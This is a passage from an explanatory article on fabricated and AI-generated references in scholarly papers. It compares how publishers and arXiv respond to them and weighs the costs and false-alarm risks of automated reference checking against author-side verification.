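Topaz's term "honest mistake" fits an author whose formatting tool accidentally corrupts references. But he and others also consider how many references are fabricated, and a formatting tool can corrupt the whole list at once. Taylor & Francis's test of "more than a small proportion" has the same weakness. Under that test, an author who used such a tool carelessly would face harsher treatment than one who invented a single source for the paper's central claim.

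arXiv avoids the question of intent by asking only whether the authors checked. Dietterich wondered in *Nature* what else authors had left unchecked if they missed something so simple. By that standard the formatter gets the full year's ban. This is harsh, but it is at least consistent, and the authors really did post something they hadn't read.

A better way to separate these cases is to ask the authors for the works they meant to cite. Someone whose tool garbled a real list can send the papers the same day, unlike someone who asked a chatbot for sources and never opened them. Chris Graf, Springer Nature's research-integrity director, says the publisher does something similar and corrects a paper if its authors can document an innocent cause and show that the rest of the paper is reliable.

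Taylor & Francis retracted an editorial in the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* by the journal's two editors and its deputy editor. At least nine of the editorial's 31 references were non-existent or had the wrong journal or authors. The publisher asked for details that would verify them. Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (2026) reports that the answers did not address the publisher's concerns and that the editors could not explain how the errors got there. The retraction was based on that failure to explain, so nobody had to prove that a chatbot was involved.

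Asking takes time, and readers may rely on the paper in the meantime. Cabanac wants publishers to warn them promptly with an expression of concern, and then decide whether to correct or retract the paper.

### Who should do the checking?

Topaz's team wants publishers to check references automatically before peer review and to screen what they have already published. It also asks indexing services to attach warnings to affected papers, and integrity databases to record fabricated references as a separate category.

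arXiv's numbers give an idea of what checking submissions would cost. Its preprints contain about 30 references each, going by the totals in Zhao and colleagues, so 40,000 preprints a month contain 1.2 million. A checker that wrongly flagged 1% of genuine references would raise about 12,000 false alarms a month. At five minutes each, they would take 1,000 hours to clear, or more than three hours a month for every moderator. The best checkers in published tests wrongly flagged at least 2%, which would double the work.

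arXiv is testing moderation tools based on language models, but Dietterich says that they are far from ready for use. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that tools exist and that the hard part is testing and installing them, especially since they go out of date quickly as AI and its users change. Software that looks up references should last longer than software that tries to recognise AI-written text, because a better chatbot doesn't change whether a cited paper exists.

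Wrongful accusation is the more serious problem. If a checker wrongly flagged 1% of valid references, about a quarter of honest papers with 30 references would have at least one flag. No one could ban authors on the basis of a flag alone, so people have to confirm each case, and they also make mistakes. If moderators wrongly upheld one false alarm in 500, they would still condemn up to 24 honest papers a month, each with several authors who could be banned for a year. Authors who cite old books, theses and journals in languages that the databases cover badly would be most at risk.

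Authors can check their references with much less effort and risk, because they should already know the cited works and a false alarm that only they see does not lead to an accusation.

But requiring authors to check their references works only if they do it, and the authors who need this check most are also the least likely to do it. Publishers already make authors responsible by requiring human oversight of AI tools, yet invented references still appear in print.

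The two approaches work best together. A journal could run the checker when the author uploads the manuscript, show the author the flagged references, and require a link, scan or library record for each before the manuscript moves forward. Editors would then examine only the references the author couldn't resolve. This might take an honest historian ten minutes, but an author whose list came from a chatbot would have to find real sources or cut the claims. A publisher that later found an invented reference would also have much better grounds for treating it as misconduct.

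This would not stop a determined cheat, who could use the flags to see which invented references to replace. Paper mills would soon learn to cite real papers at random. Editors would then receive references that exist but don't support the text, and no one can yet screen for those reliably.
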